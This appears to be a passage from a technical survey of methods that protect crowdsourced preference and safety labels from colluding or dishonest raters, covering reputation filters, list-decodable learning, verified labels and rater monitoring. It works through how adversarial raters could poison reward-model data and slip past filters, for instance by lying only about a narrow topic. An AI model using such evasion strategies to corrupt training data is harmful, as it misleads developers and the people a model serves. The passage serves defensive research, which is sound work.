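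In their 2020 experiments, they added simulated adversaries to 17 public crowdsourcing datasets and compared their method with twelve others, including majority voting and EM. Their method was the most accurate on 16 of the datasets, and the exception was one whose ordinary raters were unreliable. On five large datasets, it was the only method that coped when about half the raters were corrupt. It tolerated far more corrupt raters than the theorem guarantees, probably because the simulated adversaries occupied random positions in the network and did not give the worst possible answers. On some datasets without adversaries, other methods were more accurate, so the protection can reduce accuracy when it isn't needed.

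### Splitting the panel in two

Traganitis and Giannakis use the full Dawid–Skene model instead of the one-coin version. With K possible answers, the agreement rate between two honest raters is a sum of K² products, so the agreement matrix for honest raters has rank at most K² apart from its diagonal. Agreement among colluders need not fit this pattern.

One method first separates the low-rank pattern from isolated irregular entries. It then tries to write each rater's column as a combination of a few other raters' columns, and sorts the raters into two groups whose members' columns help to reconstruct one another. The developer trusts either the larger group or the one that contains a known honest rater.

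The choice affects how many adversaries the method can handle. In a panel of 60 with three possible answers, the majority rule fails once half the raters are adversaries. With a trusted rater, the method needs more than K² honest raters, where K is the number of possible answers. Here K² is 9, so in principle the method could handle 50 adversaries. The analysis assumes that honest raters err independently and do better than chance, and that adversaries may coordinate but cannot see honest raters' answers. Traganitis and Giannakis do not prove that the method finds the adversaries, and leave this to future work.

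The method uses EM to merge the suspected group's answers into a single vote per item, rather than discarding them all. It then adds that vote to the honest group's votes as if it came from one more rater. Any honest people wrongly placed in the suspected group therefore keep a little influence.

In their 2021 simulations, 60 raters each labelled about a fifth of 5,000 items, and 30% of the raters colluded on false answers to some items. When the colluders answered all other items perfectly, the method identified nearly all of them. When they made ordinary mistakes on the other items, the method identified them if they had corrupted many items, but put all the raters in one group if they had corrupted only a few. The researchers also added simulated adversaries to six real datasets, where both versions of the method usually beat Ma and Olshevsky's. On some of these datasets, accuracy dipped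 when only 10% of raters were adversaries, perhaps because the grouping step works badly when groups differ greatly in size.

### Penalties for disagreement

A reputation score is simpler to compute. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a basic method that penalizes raters when they disagree on an item. Each of the two answers carries a penalty of 1, split equally among the raters who chose it. In a four-to-one split, the lone dissenter receives 1 and the other four receive 0.25 each. The method averages each rater's penalties, removes the rater with the highest average, recalculates and repeats.

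They analyse adversaries who give the same answer to every item. These adversaries receive higher penalties than honest raters on average only if the honest share times honest raters' average accuracy exceeds one half, the same limit as for a majority vote. A second condition makes the limit stricter when the adversaries' fixed answer is usually right. Removing everyone who always answers A would not work, because some honest raters may have received only items for which A is right.

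If the number of labels per rater grows with the logarithm of the number of raters, the filter eventually identifies all of these adversaries and correctly keeps every honest rater with above-average accuracy. It may still flag honest raters with low accuracy, no matter how many labels they give, because their answers resemble an adversary's.

Jagabathula and colleagues tried removing between one and ten raters from five real datasets, using this method and a stricter version. At the best number of removals, the stricter version improved majority voting by 0.5 to 6.2 percentage points, but a developer without the right answers could not have picked that number. Across all the numbers they tried, the stricter version matched or improved the accuracy of the voting method it was paired with in about 70% of cases and lowered it in the rest.

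Many of the removed raters had given nearly the same answer every time or had answered without regard to the truth. Others were accurate on only one of the two types of item. In a dataset on whether tweets were positive or negative, four of the removed raters were of this second kind, and the researchers suggest that such raters may see a subjective question differently. For subjective tasks, the researchers define the true label as the majority opinion of the population, so any minority opinion counts as an error.

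Repeated removal makes this worse. Suppose ten honest raters label every item, and seven always prefer brief answers while three always prefer detailed ones. Each of the three receives an average penalty of 0.33, and each of the seven receives 0.14. After the filter removes one of the three, the other two each receive 0.5. After it removes another, the last one receives 1. A third removal leaves only raters who prefer brief answers.

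### Where to set the threshold

A filter can keep an adversary or drop an honest rater, and with few labels per rater, reducing one error increases the other. Consider 1,000 raters who give 20 labels each. The filter counts how often each rater agrees with the majority of the others, and removes anyone who falls below a threshold. The panel consists of 800 honest raters with mainstream views, who agree with the majority on 80% of items, 100 honest raters with unusual views, who agree on 60%, and 100 adversaries, who agree on 40%. The expected results are:

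| Removed if agreements out of 20 are | Adversaries kept | Mainstream raters dropped | Unusual raters dropped | Unusual raters as a share of honest raters left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 24 | under 1 | 13 | 9.8% |
| Fewer than 12 | 6 | 8 | 40 | 7.0% |
| Fewer than 14 | 1 | 69 | 75 | 3.3% |

Before filtering, people with unusual views made up 11.1% of the honest raters. The middle threshold removes 94% of adversaries and only 1% of mainstream raters, but it also removes 40% of the honest minority. A developer who tracked only the first two figures would miss this loss and think the threshold excellent. A reward model trained on the remaining labels would underestimate how many people hold the minority's views.

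With 200 labels per rater and a threshold of 100 agreements, all three error rates fall below 1%. The threshold works only because the adversaries in the example agree with the majority less often than the minority does. If the adversaries also agreed with the majority on 60% of items, as the minority does, no threshold could separate the two groups, however many labels each rater gave.

### Filtering raters for inconsistency

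A filter can also compare each rater's answers with one another. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the ratings used to train language models do not express a stable preference. Their results show how much a filter can change a dataset, although they were looking for unstable answers rather than adversaries.

They reanalysed two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of conversations with language models. The other is *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Many of the prompts were deliberately borderline, so people were likely to disagree about them.

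Some ratings were clearly unstable. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, but it has three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts differed by more than 30 points.

For the filter, however, they used a less direct measure. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the theme labels on which all three models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within the theme by the variance expected in a random selection of the same number of that rater's scores. A ratio near 0 means the rater gave nearly the same score to every prompt in the theme, and a ratio near 1 means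 the scores varied about as much within the theme as in a random selection.

They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and used a score of 50 as the dividing line. Compared with samples from the whole panel, samples from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of 150 prompts (11.3%), and samples from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). These counts add up to 28, or 18.7% of prompts, which may be the source of the reported 18.6%.

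The more consistent half also scored prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. The paper describes this gap as the shift that filtering causes. If the halves are equal in size, dropping one moves the panel's average by only half the gap, or about 6.6 points.

These results show that the choice of raters can change the labels a safety system learns from, and can shift them in one direction. Whether the filtered labels are more accurate remains unknown, because the prompts have no verified answers. A small change in the average can also flip the verdict on a borderline prompt, and PluriHarms includes many of these by design.

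The ratio may penalise careful raters. A rater who gives 20 to the harmless prompts and 90 to the dangerous ones in each theme has a ratio near 1, while a rater who gives 90 to every prompt about hacking and 20 to every prompt about medicine has a ratio near 0, even if some of the hacking prompts are harmless. Li and colleagues generated their prompts at eleven levels of harm, so a good rater should often give very different scores within a theme.

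Repeating an item is a more direct test. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each rater 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between, and say that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one person's consistency. This would expose careless raters, but a liar who remembers their false answer would pass. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency improves a reward model.

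### Who the filter leaves out

Disagreement in PluriHarms was partly systematic. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity tended to rate prompts as more harmful, while more educated people tended to rate them as less harmful. Personal traits explained about 2% of the variation in ratings on their own and about 7% with their interactions included, while features of the prompts explained 27%. The effect of traits is small, but a filter that treats all disagreement as error would discard some real differences between people.

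Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted a rater's inconsistency, so their filter was probably not removing one demographic group. But it did tend to remove lenient raters, and leniency about harm can be an honest opinion. They also found that inconsistency varied smoothly across the panel, with no separate cluster of bad raters, so any cut-off would have been somewhat arbitrary.

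A developer can reduce the harm from removing raters by treating a low score as a reason to investigate and by keeping the removed labels so that others can compare results with and without them. If the removed raters agree with one another on a recognisable set of questions, they may be a minority with its own views or a group of colluders, and the developer cannot tell which from their answers alone.

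### The harm that gets past a filter

An adversary who agrees with other raters on most items can pass all of these filters, but they have to give mostly honest labels to do it, which limits how many false ones they can give.

In the threshold example, suppose an adversary reverses a mainstream rater's answer on a share x of its items and answers like one on the rest. Its agreement rate is then 0.8 − 0.6x. With 20 labels per rater and a threshold of 12, it can lie on a third of its items and still pass about 60% of the time. If such adversaries make up 10% of the panel, about 3% of all labels are false. With 200 labels per rater, a developer could raise the threshold to about 147 and still lose only 1% of mainstream raters. The adversary could then lie on only about 11% of its items, but the filter would remove almost every honest rater with unusual views.

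This limit applies to the dataset as a whole and gives little protection to a narrow topic. As with reliability weights, an adversary can lie about every item on a topic that makes up 2% of the data and lose very little agreement, here about one percentage point. For such a topic, random assignment matters more than the filter.

Jagabathula and colleagues prove a limit on how many items' labels adversaries can change under their stricter method, even if the adversaries collude, have unlimited computing power and see all the honest labels. When raters disagree on an item, the method assigns the whole penalty for each side to one rater on that side, spreading these penalties as evenly as possible across raters. The item then takes the answer of whichever of the two raters has the lower total penalty. Suppose 1,000 honest raters who never err label 10,000 items, and the penalties for their answers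 can be spread evenly at ten per rater. Then 30 adversaries can change the labels of at most 600 items, however they answer. No method that relies on the labels alone can guarantee complete protection. If each item has five honest labels, 30 adversaries can always make the right answer to at least three items impossible to determine.

The limit of 600 items holds only if honest raters are almost always right. If a fifth of them sometimes make mistakes, the limit rises to at least 2,600, and if all of them do, it rises to the whole dataset. The limit is therefore more useful for factual labels than for preferences, where honest people regularly disagree.

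## Using a few verified labels when most raters may be dishonest

Most filters and reliability weights need an honest majority because they compare raters with one another. If dishonest raters outnumber honest ones, the developer needs some answers from outside the panel. In theory a handful of verified labels can be enough, but the methods that work with so few require the honest raters either to give many labels or to be very accurate.

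### Imposter groups

When only a minority of raters are honest, a developer needs some ratings of their own. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) show why in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* with the following construction. Suppose 1,000 raters judge a large set of items and only 200 are honest, so α = 0.2. The adversary divides its 800 accounts into four groups of 200. Each group rates as the honest raters do but with the items shuffled, so it might rate item 17 the way honest raters rate item 402.

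Members of an imposter group agree with one another as often as honest raters do, and they give as many high ratings. A learner that knows who gave each label, and has many labels per item, can find the five groups but cannot tell which one is honest, so a guess has a one in five chance of being right. The adversary can achieve this without a majority on any item, as long as each imposter group's ratings differ from the honest group's and are equally consistent.

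### A list of candidate answers

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, asked whether such symmetries are the only real obstacle. If they are, a learner that cannot identify the true answer might still narrow it down to a few possibilities. This is list-decodable learning, which Balcan and colleagues introduced in 2008 by analogy with error-correcting codes. A problem is list-decodable with list size m and error τ if an efficient algorithm can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within τ of the truth.

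We can expect a short list because corrupt data either resemble the honest data and shift the answer only slightly, or differ a lot and form their own cluster, which the learner can separate. At α = 0.2, the panel can contain at most five non-overlapping groups as large as the honest one.

To choose from the list, the developer needs outside information. In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the learner receives a large dataset in which an unknown share α of the points come from the honest distribution and the rest are arbitrary. It also receives v verified points, which are known to come from the honest distribution. A "point" can be a single label or a rater's whole record.

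A method for solving either problem can be used to solve the other. A developer who has a list of candidate answers can use verified points to choose one. If a method needs three verified points and the developer has none, the developer can run it on random trios of untrusted points and list the resulting answers. At α = 0.2, one trio in 125 is entirely honest, so 375 trios include an honest one with probability 95%. But the list grows as (1/α)^v, where v is the number of verified points the method needs, so a method that needs 20 would produce a list of about 95 trillion answers.

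### Choosing from the list

Suppose that the learner has found the five groups and taken each group's majority vote on every item, which gives five answer keys. The honest key is right on 90% of items, and each shuffled key is right on about half. The developer picks 20 items at random, checks their answers carefully and counts how many each key got right. A typical result would be:

| Group | Matches with 20 verified labels |
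|---|---|
| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 5 | 12 |

The developer keeps group 3. The chance that any of the four imposter keys equals or beats the honest key is under 1%. With 10 verified labels it could be as high as 12%.

Every ten additional verified labels divide this chance by about ten. With 50 groups there would be 49 imposter keys instead of four, and 30 verified labels would bring the risk back to about 1%. This is why about log m verified points are enough to choose among m candidates, as Charikar and colleagues state. The number of wrong candidates grows in proportion to m, while the chance of choosing any given one falls exponentially with the number of verified labels.

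Rejecting a candidate that is nearly right takes more verified labels. If a false key is wrong on a share τ of items, it passes v random checks with probability (1 − τ)^v. Suppose the honest key never errs. To reject four false keys with 99% confidence, the developer needs 57 verified labels if τ is 10% and about 300 if τ is 2%. Catching an imposter group that lies only about a topic covering 2% of the data therefore takes many random checks, and a developer who worries about particular topics should verify extra items from them.

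Verified opinions are also less informative than verified facts. If each verified label is one honest person's choice, the developer needs about 65 labels to distinguish a 60% preference for A from a 40% preference with 95% confidence. The adversary must not know in advance which items the developer will verify. Steinhardt and colleagues ensure this by having the manager rate items only after all the raters have finished.

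### How accurate the best candidate is

The clearest case that Charikar and colleagues work out is the estimation of an average. Suppose that a developer describes each rater by d numbers, such as how strongly the rater's choices favour long answers or cautious ones, and wants the average profile of the honest raters. Honest profiles vary around that average with a standard deviation of at most σ in any direction. Given at least d/α raters, the algorithm returns O(1/α) candidate averages, and with high probability the closest of them is within

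O(σ√(log(2/α)/α))

of the truth. Apart from the logarithm, this error is of order σ/√α. If α is at least 0.51, one candidate is enough.

The factor 1/√α arises because a candidate group may contain only some of the honest raters, mixed with imposters close to them, and those honest raters may not be representative of the rest. In a population with standard deviation σ, the average of a subgroup that makes up a share α can differ from the population average by up to σ√((1 − α)/α), which is 2σ at α = 0.2.

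An error of about 2σ is more useful when d is large. One honest rater's profile can typically be σ√d from the average, or 10σ if d = 100. Averaging v verified profiles reduces the distance to about σ√(d/v), so with d = 10,000 a developer would need about 2,000 verified profiles to match σ/√α without the untrusted data. The number of verified profiles needed to pick from a short list does not grow with d. When d = 1, as when the developer wants only the share of people who prefer A, a single verified record is typically within σ of the average, so the list does not help.

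The algorithm works for many learning problems besides averages. It gives each data point its own set of parameters, fits all of them at once, and adds a penalty for the size of the smallest ellipse that contains them. A corrupt point can then influence an honest point's parameters only by stretching the ellipse. To find the points responsible for any stretching, the algorithm checks whether some average of many other points' parameters would fit each point nearly as well as its own parameters do. Honest points pass this test because they have plenty of similar points. The algorithm reduces the weight of points that fail, then fits everything again. Charikar and colleagues prove that the honest points lose at most half of their total weight before the ellipse becomes small enough. The algorithm then looks for clusters and runs again on each one to produce the list.

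Charikar and colleagues' general guarantee is weak for the logistic loss, which reward models minimise when they fit Bradley–Terry scores. For a linear classifier with this loss, the guaranteed gap to the best rule is of order 1/√α, which is more than 1 if we ignore constants. A classifier that gives both labels equal probability on every item has a loss of only ln 2, or about 0.69. Charikar and colleagues call the bound "essentially vacuous" here. A developer could still use the method on rater profiles, then train a reward model on the labels from the group of raters chosen using the verified data.

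### Finding the best items with the manager's own ratings

Steinhardt and colleagues apply the same idea to a more concrete task. A manager has M items of varying quality, such as outputs a developer wants to use as training examples, and wants to find the best fraction β of them. Each of N raters scores k randomly chosen items on a scale from 0 to 1. A fraction α of the raters are reliable, and the others may collude with full knowledge of how the reliable ones behave. The manager also rates k₀ items.

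The learner cannot simply compare raters in pairs, because in a large dataset two raters will almost never have scored the same item. Instead it reconstructs a full table with one row per rater and one column per item, where a 1 marks each item in that rater's top share β. Reliable raters have nearly the same favourites, so their rows should be nearly identical. The learner chooses the marks that collect the highest total of observed scores, subject to two constraints:

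- Each row can mark at most βM items. Without this cap, a spammer who gave top scores to half of the items would have more influence than an honest rater who gave them to a tenth.
- The table's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values, must stay below a limit. This number tends to be small when a few patterns explain all the rows, so the limit forces raters with similar tastes to share a pattern and averages out their random errors.

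The limit on the nuclear norm must be loose enough to allow 1/α different groups, because the adversary can supply that many shuffled copies of the honest pattern. Corrupt rows can affect honest ones only through this limit, and most of the new work in the proof bounds that effect.

In the second stage, the learner uses the manager's ratings to choose between groups. It scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items marked in it, then averages the αN highest-scoring rows. Finally, it uses randomised rounding to turn that average into a set of items.

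With equal numbers of raters and items, the theorem promises with 99% probability a set whose average quality is at most τ below that of the truly best set, provided that

k ≥ Ω(1/(βα³τ⁴)) and k₀ ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβτ))/(βτ²)),

where Ω(·) means "at least a constant times". Neither number depends on how many raters or items there are. With α = 0.5, β = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, and before constants and logarithms, the manager has to rate about 1,000 items and every rater about 800,000. If one rating takes three minutes, that is 50 hours of work for the manager and 20 years of full-time work for each rater. The dataset would also have to contain at least 800,000 items.

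Steinhardt and colleagues say that their bound for raters is probably not optimal. They suggest that the true requirement might be of order log(1/α)/(min(α, β)τ²), by loose analogy with results on finding communities in networks. The difference is very large (constants and logarithms again omitted, with β = 0.1):

| Honest share (α) | Tolerance (τ) | Manager's ratings | Ratings per rater, proven | Ratings per rater, conjectured |
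|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 800,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 110 | 9,900 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 12.5 million | 1,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 110 | 154,000 | 110 |

The method needs close to the fewest manager ratings possible. When α is no larger than β, any method needs at least order 1/(βτ²) ratings from the manager to succeed.

The theorem uses a broader definition of a reliable rater. Reliable raters can be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank items in roughly the same order and make their mistakes independently of one another. Less consistent raters weaken the guarantee. If items are either good or bad and reliable raters match the manager 60% of the time, the guaranteed limit on the shortfall in quality is three times as large as for raters whose scores match the manager's on average. Bringing that limit back down takes 81 times as many ratings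 from each rater, because the number required depends on the fourth power of τ.

### Testing raters on the items that divide them

Steinhardt and colleagues' method sorts the items in a dataset but doesn't produce a rule for judging new ones, which a reward model needs. *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Awasthi, Blum and colleagues, 2017) shows how to learn such a rule with far fewer labels, but under the much stronger assumption that a share α of the raters are perfect. Perfect raters label every item according to one true rule from a known family, while the other raters can do anything.

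Perfect raters always agree with one another, so every item is useful. Suppose α = 0.2. If more than 80% of raters give the same answer to an item, some perfect raters must be among them, so the answer is right and the developer need not verify it. If the raters are more divided, the item is a good test, and the developer verifies its answer and from then on uses only the raters who got it right. The algorithm estimates the split from a sample, so it leaves a margin for error and treats an item as a test when at most about 90% of raters agree on it. Each test therefore removes at least about a tenth of the panel.

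Removing a share α/2 of the panel lowers 1/α by 0.5. In this example 1/α starts at 5 and cannot fall below 1, so the developer needs at most eight verified answers. Awasthi and colleagues give a general limit of 2/α and say that one verified answer is enough when α is 0.4. Verified answers would quickly remove shuffled imposter groups. If half of the remaining imposters fail each test, four verified answers raise the honest share from 20% to 80%.

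Awasthi and colleagues call this step pruning. The algorithm then uses only raters who agreed with the verified answers. Unlike in an ordinary entrance test, the adversary's behaviour determines the questions. If accounts lie together on an item, either they split the panel and the item becomes a test question, or they are too few to change the panel's answer.

The total number of labels stays within a factor of order 1/α of what a single perfect rater would need to give, and each rater labels only about 1/α items. Majority voting would cost more even with an honest majority, because the number of votes per item has to grow with the logarithm of the dataset's size if every verdict is to be right. Awasthi and colleagues avoid this by training three rough rules and taking their majority vote:

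1. The learner trains the first rule on a small random sample whose labels it has confirmed with many votes.
2. It trains the second on a sample in which half of the items are ones that the first rule gets wrong.
3. It trains the third on items where the first two disagree.

If each of the three rules has an error rate of p on its own kind of sample, their majority vote has an error rate of at most 3p² − 2p³. Three rules with 5% error give a combined error of about 0.7%, and learning a rule with 5% error takes a much smaller sample than learning one with 0.7% error. To find the first rule's mistakes with few labels, the learner asks one rater at a time about an item and drops the item once a majority of the answers agree with the rule. If 70% of raters are perfect, this takes at most 2.5 labels on average for an item that the rule got right.

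Raters can plausibly be perfect on questions with clear answers, such as whether a program passes its tests, but not on preferences. If honest raters match the verified answer 73% of the time, only 21% of them will get five verified questions right, and only 4% will get ten right. Imposters who are right half the time pass less often, so screening raises the share of honest raters on the panel, but it also excludes most of the honest raters. An adversary who knows the verified answers would pass more often than honest raters do.

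Awasthi and colleagues note that when no rater is perfect, learning the rule can be as hard as agnostic learning, in which no rule in the family has to fit the labels and for which no efficient general method is known. Their method can still identify every good rater if good raters err on at most a share τ of items and all others err on at least 4τ, because two good raters then disagree on at most 2τ of items, while a good and a bad rater disagree on at least 3τ. But this method again requires most raters to be good.

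### Honest raters who sometimes err

*Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (Zeng and Shen, 2023) relaxes the assumption a little. Honest raters may err at random on any item, and their error probability can vary between items but must stay below α/16. The number of verified labels and the overhead per item still do not grow with the size of the dataset. At α = 0.2, though, honest raters must be right more than 98.75% of the time.

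The pruning rule changes only slightly. Corrupt raters and mistaken honest ones together give at most about 80% of the answers to any item, so an answer given by a larger share of raters is still right. The adversary must again either tell the truth or lie, and lying gives the developer a test that removes many of the adversary's accounts.

Zeng and Shen point out that a majority can be wrong without any adversary. In one study they cite, more than 60% of respondents agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it is Harrisburg). Verified answers help against a shared mistake in the same way they help against a conspiracy, as long as enough raters know the right answer.

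They also let raters compare two items and say which is more likely to belong to a category, for example which of two outputs is more likely to be harmful. If the true rule is a threshold on some underlying score, correct comparisons put the items in order, and the learner only has to find where the label changes. The number of ordinary labels then grows with the logarithm of d/τ instead of with d/τ itself, where d measures the complexity of the family of rules and τ is the target error. The total number of questions does not fall, because comparisons replace the labels.

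This result does not carry over to preference data, even though that data also consists of comparisons. The error limit applies to every pair, including pairs with almost equal scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater is wrong about such pairs nearly half the time, and the error rate falls to 1.25% only when the two scores differ by about 4.4.

### Very small honest groups

All of these methods become expensive as α shrinks. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, ask how small it can be when each rater gives k yes-or-no labels on randomly chosen items. If honest raters err independently with probability p, the learner can recover nearly all the true answers whenever

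α > 1/(2 − 2p)^k,

given enough raters and a fixed number of verified answers. With ten labels per rater and no errors, an honest share of just over 1 in 1,024 is sufficient.

The formula comes from counting the 2^k possible patterns of answers to a set of k items. An honest rater gives the fully correct pattern with probability (1 − p)^k, so when the condition holds, this pattern makes up more than 1/2^k of the records for that set, whatever the other raters do. Some other pattern must then appear less often than 1/2^k, and the learner can rule it out. Each set of k items excludes only a little, but the many sets together leave only a limited number of substantially different answer keys. The learner uses the verified answers to choose among these.

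At or below the threshold, the adversary can fill in the remaining records so that every pattern is equally common. The dataset then contains no information, so the condition cannot be weakened.

For k = 1 and raters who are right 73% of the time, the threshold is 68.5%, or ε = 31.5%, the same limit as for a majority vote. Longer records lower it quickly, but the number of raters must be at least of order M^k for M items, so that every set of k items has many raters. For 1,000 items this gives:

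| Labels per rater (k) | Smallest α, no errors | Smallest α, raters right 73% of the time | Order of the number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 68.5% | a thousand |
| 2 | 25% | 47% | a million |
| 3 | 12.5% | 32% | a billion |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.3% | 10³⁰ |

Only the first two rows are realistic for paid labelling, though a very large consumer service might approach the third. Steinhardt and colleagues study the opposite setting, with few raters and very long records. Meister and Valiant argue that low-rank methods like theirs cannot work with such small honest shares when records are short, because a table with at most k entries per row always has an exact fit of rank k. Such a fit can describe about k groups of raters, whereas the pattern method can pick out one group in 2^k.

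The number of verified answers needed does not depend on the number of items. To reach an error rate of τ, the fast algorithm needs on the order of 2^(2k)/τ verified answers, ignoring logarithms, and a slower one needs on the order of k/τ. With k = 3 and τ = 10%, that is 640 and 30 verified answers before constants. Some mistakes are unavoidable. If the only excluded pattern for each set of items is "all false", the learner cannot find the few false items without verifying nearly everything.

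Meister and Valiant also have in mind uses that don't involve adversaries. Suppose a company holds product ratings from a mixed population and wants to know what full-time students like, but never recorded who was a student. It could hire a few students to rate a random selection of products, use their answers as the verified data and recover the preferences of the students already in the dataset. The filters in the previous section treated minority opinions as errors, whereas this method can recover them. The learner treats as honest whichever group supplies the verified labels, so if those labels come from one part of the population, the method will recover the views of that part.

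### Longer lists and smaller errors

When honest profiles follow a Gaussian distribution, later algorithms reduce the error in Charikar and colleagues' result from order σ/√α to order σ√log(1/α), still with a list of about 1/α candidates. No list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can achieve a smaller order of error. The error therefore still exceeds one standard deviation when α is small, and verified data cannot reduce it if the developer uses them only to choose from the list.

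Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, show that a longer list removes this barrier. For Gaussian profiles with σ = 1 and no correlation between their components, a list of size

L = exp(O(log²(1/α)/τ²))

contains a candidate within any chosen distance τ of the true average. They prove that the exponent is right up to a constant, so a shorter list would fail. The list length does not depend on d, and nobody had previously known whether such a list existed.

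Choosing from the list takes about log L/τ² verified profiles. A developer who ignored the untrusted data and simply averaged verified profiles would need about d/τ². The untrusted data therefore save work only when d is larger than log L. At α = 0.2 and d = 1,000, ignoring constants, the figures are:

| Target error (τ) | List length (L) | Verified profiles with untrusted data | Verified profiles alone |
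|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 30,000 | 40 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | about 10¹¹² | 26,000 | 100,000 |

Cutting the number of verified profiles from 4,000 to 40 would matter a great deal, but no developer can do this yet. The number of untrusted profiles the algorithm needs grows exponentially with L, and its running time grows even faster. Chen and colleagues describe the running time as polynomial when α and τ are fixed constants. That is true as d grows, but when L is 30,000, even the part that doesn't depend on d is astronomically large.

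The result also depends on the honest data being Gaussian. Real rater profiles summarize a limited number of choices, their components are usually correlated, and honest people may fall into several clusters instead of one. Even for Gaussian data, the best way to combine a large untrusted dataset with a small verified one is unsettled. Chen and colleagues cite recent work that describes the optimal error rate for semi-verified learning as an open question.

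## Using verified data to test raters and correct labels

Developers can also use verified labels in ways that don't require a list of candidate answers. They can test each rater against the verified labels, estimate and correct the errors in the other labels, or use the verified labels as a seed for labeling a much larger set by machine. These methods can work even when most raters are dishonest, but they fail when the verified items don't cover what the adversary targets.

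### How many gold questions a test needs

A gold question is an item with a verified answer that a developer mixes into a rater's ordinary work. Suppose an acceptable rater gives the verified answer 75% of the time. That is realistic for preference data: in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, people working without AI tools matched the verified label on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones. The developer wants to catch 80% of raters whose accuracy is only 60%, and to fail no more than 5% of acceptable ones. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed is about

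[(1.645 · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) + 0.842 · √(p₂(1 − p₂))) / (p₁ − p₂)]²,

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% error and 80% power. For 75% and 60% the answer is 56 questions, with a pass mark of 37. The number rises steeply as the poor rater gets closer to the acceptable one:

| Accuracy of the rater to be caught | Gold questions needed |
|---|---|
| 25% (reverses every honest answer) | about 6 |
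| 50% (guesses) | about 21 |
| 60% | about 56 |
| 70% | about 480 |

For a workforce of 1,000, a 56-question test uses 56,000 labels, or 28% of the work if each rater gives 200 labels in total. The Skywork team estimates $0.10 to $0.70 per verified pair, so preparing the same 56 questions for everyone would cost less than $40. But an operator with several accounts could notice the repeated questions. Fresh questions for every rater would cost between $5,600 and $39,200 and, at the team's pace of 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week, take roughly four to six and a half months to prepare. A shared pool of 5,000 questions is a reasonable compromise, since two accounts would then share fewer than one gold question on average.

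If 900 of the 1,000 raters are acceptable and 100 are poor, the 5% error rate means that the test fails about 45 acceptable raters, along with about 80 poor ones. More than a third of the raters who fail are therefore acceptable. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% takes about 136 questions per rater.

An adversary that can't recognise the gold questions has to limit its lies to avoid detection. Reversing 30% of its answers at random would lower its accuracy from 75% to 60%, a drop that the 56 questions would usually detect. Lying only about a topic that makes up 2% of the items would lower its accuracy to 74%, and detecting that would take nearly 12,000 questions.

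### Monitoring and paying raters

Many preference items have no right answer to test raters against. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who judges a share c of comparisons carefully and chooses at random between the two outputs on the rest. When careful, the rater picks each output as often as the population would. The study compares two ways for the company to estimate c.

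The first is to have an expert label some of the same pairs and count agreements. Suppose people, including experts, split 75 to 25 on every pair. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert 62.5% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of pairs agrees 60% of the time. By the formula above, telling these two raters apart takes about 2,300 checked labels. An ideal test that also used the population's split on each pair would do better, and Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated a lower limit on its errors for four preference datasets. On three of them, even the ideal test needs 100 to 500 checked labels per rater to reach a reasonable error level. On the fourth, where most pairs have a clear winner, it needs far fewer. They conclude that expert checking is impractical for a rater who produces about 1,000 labels a week.

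Their alternative is to show the rater some pairs twice, as Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend. If a careful rater contradicts their own earlier answer 1% of the time, repeat answers match 99% of the time for the fully careful rater and about 89% of the time for the one who is careful on 80% of pairs. About 27 repeated pairs are enough to tell the two raters apart. The method doesn't require an expert or penalise people with unusual tastes.

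Expert checks work better than repeat tests against a rater who consistently reverses every honest preference. Such a rater passes the repeat test but agrees with the expert only 37.5% of the time, so about two dozen expert checks would expose them. Expert checks are still a poor way to measure small lapses in effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues state that they don't assume bad intent, so their argument for self-consistency covers only carelessness.

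The second half of the study covers how to pay raters when the company sees only a noisy measure of their care. It compares a bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises in proportion to the measured score. Raters in the model dislike uncertain income, so noise in the measurement costs the company money. With n monitored labels, the loss compared with perfect observation shrinks as 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and as 1/n under proportional pay, and no contract can do better than 1/n. At n = 100, ignoring constants, the losses are about 0.047 and 0.01. Frick and colleagues had earlier favoured bonuses, but they assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort.

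Better monitoring also makes the contracts cheaper. With the figures above and a target of 90% care, the study's formula implies that proportional pay based on expert agreement needs about 66 times as many checks as pay based on self-consistency. These results come from theory and simulation, not trials with paid raters. A consistent liar would collect full pay under any contract based on self-consistency alone, so a developer using such a contract should keep some expert checks.

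### Estimating the errors and undoing them

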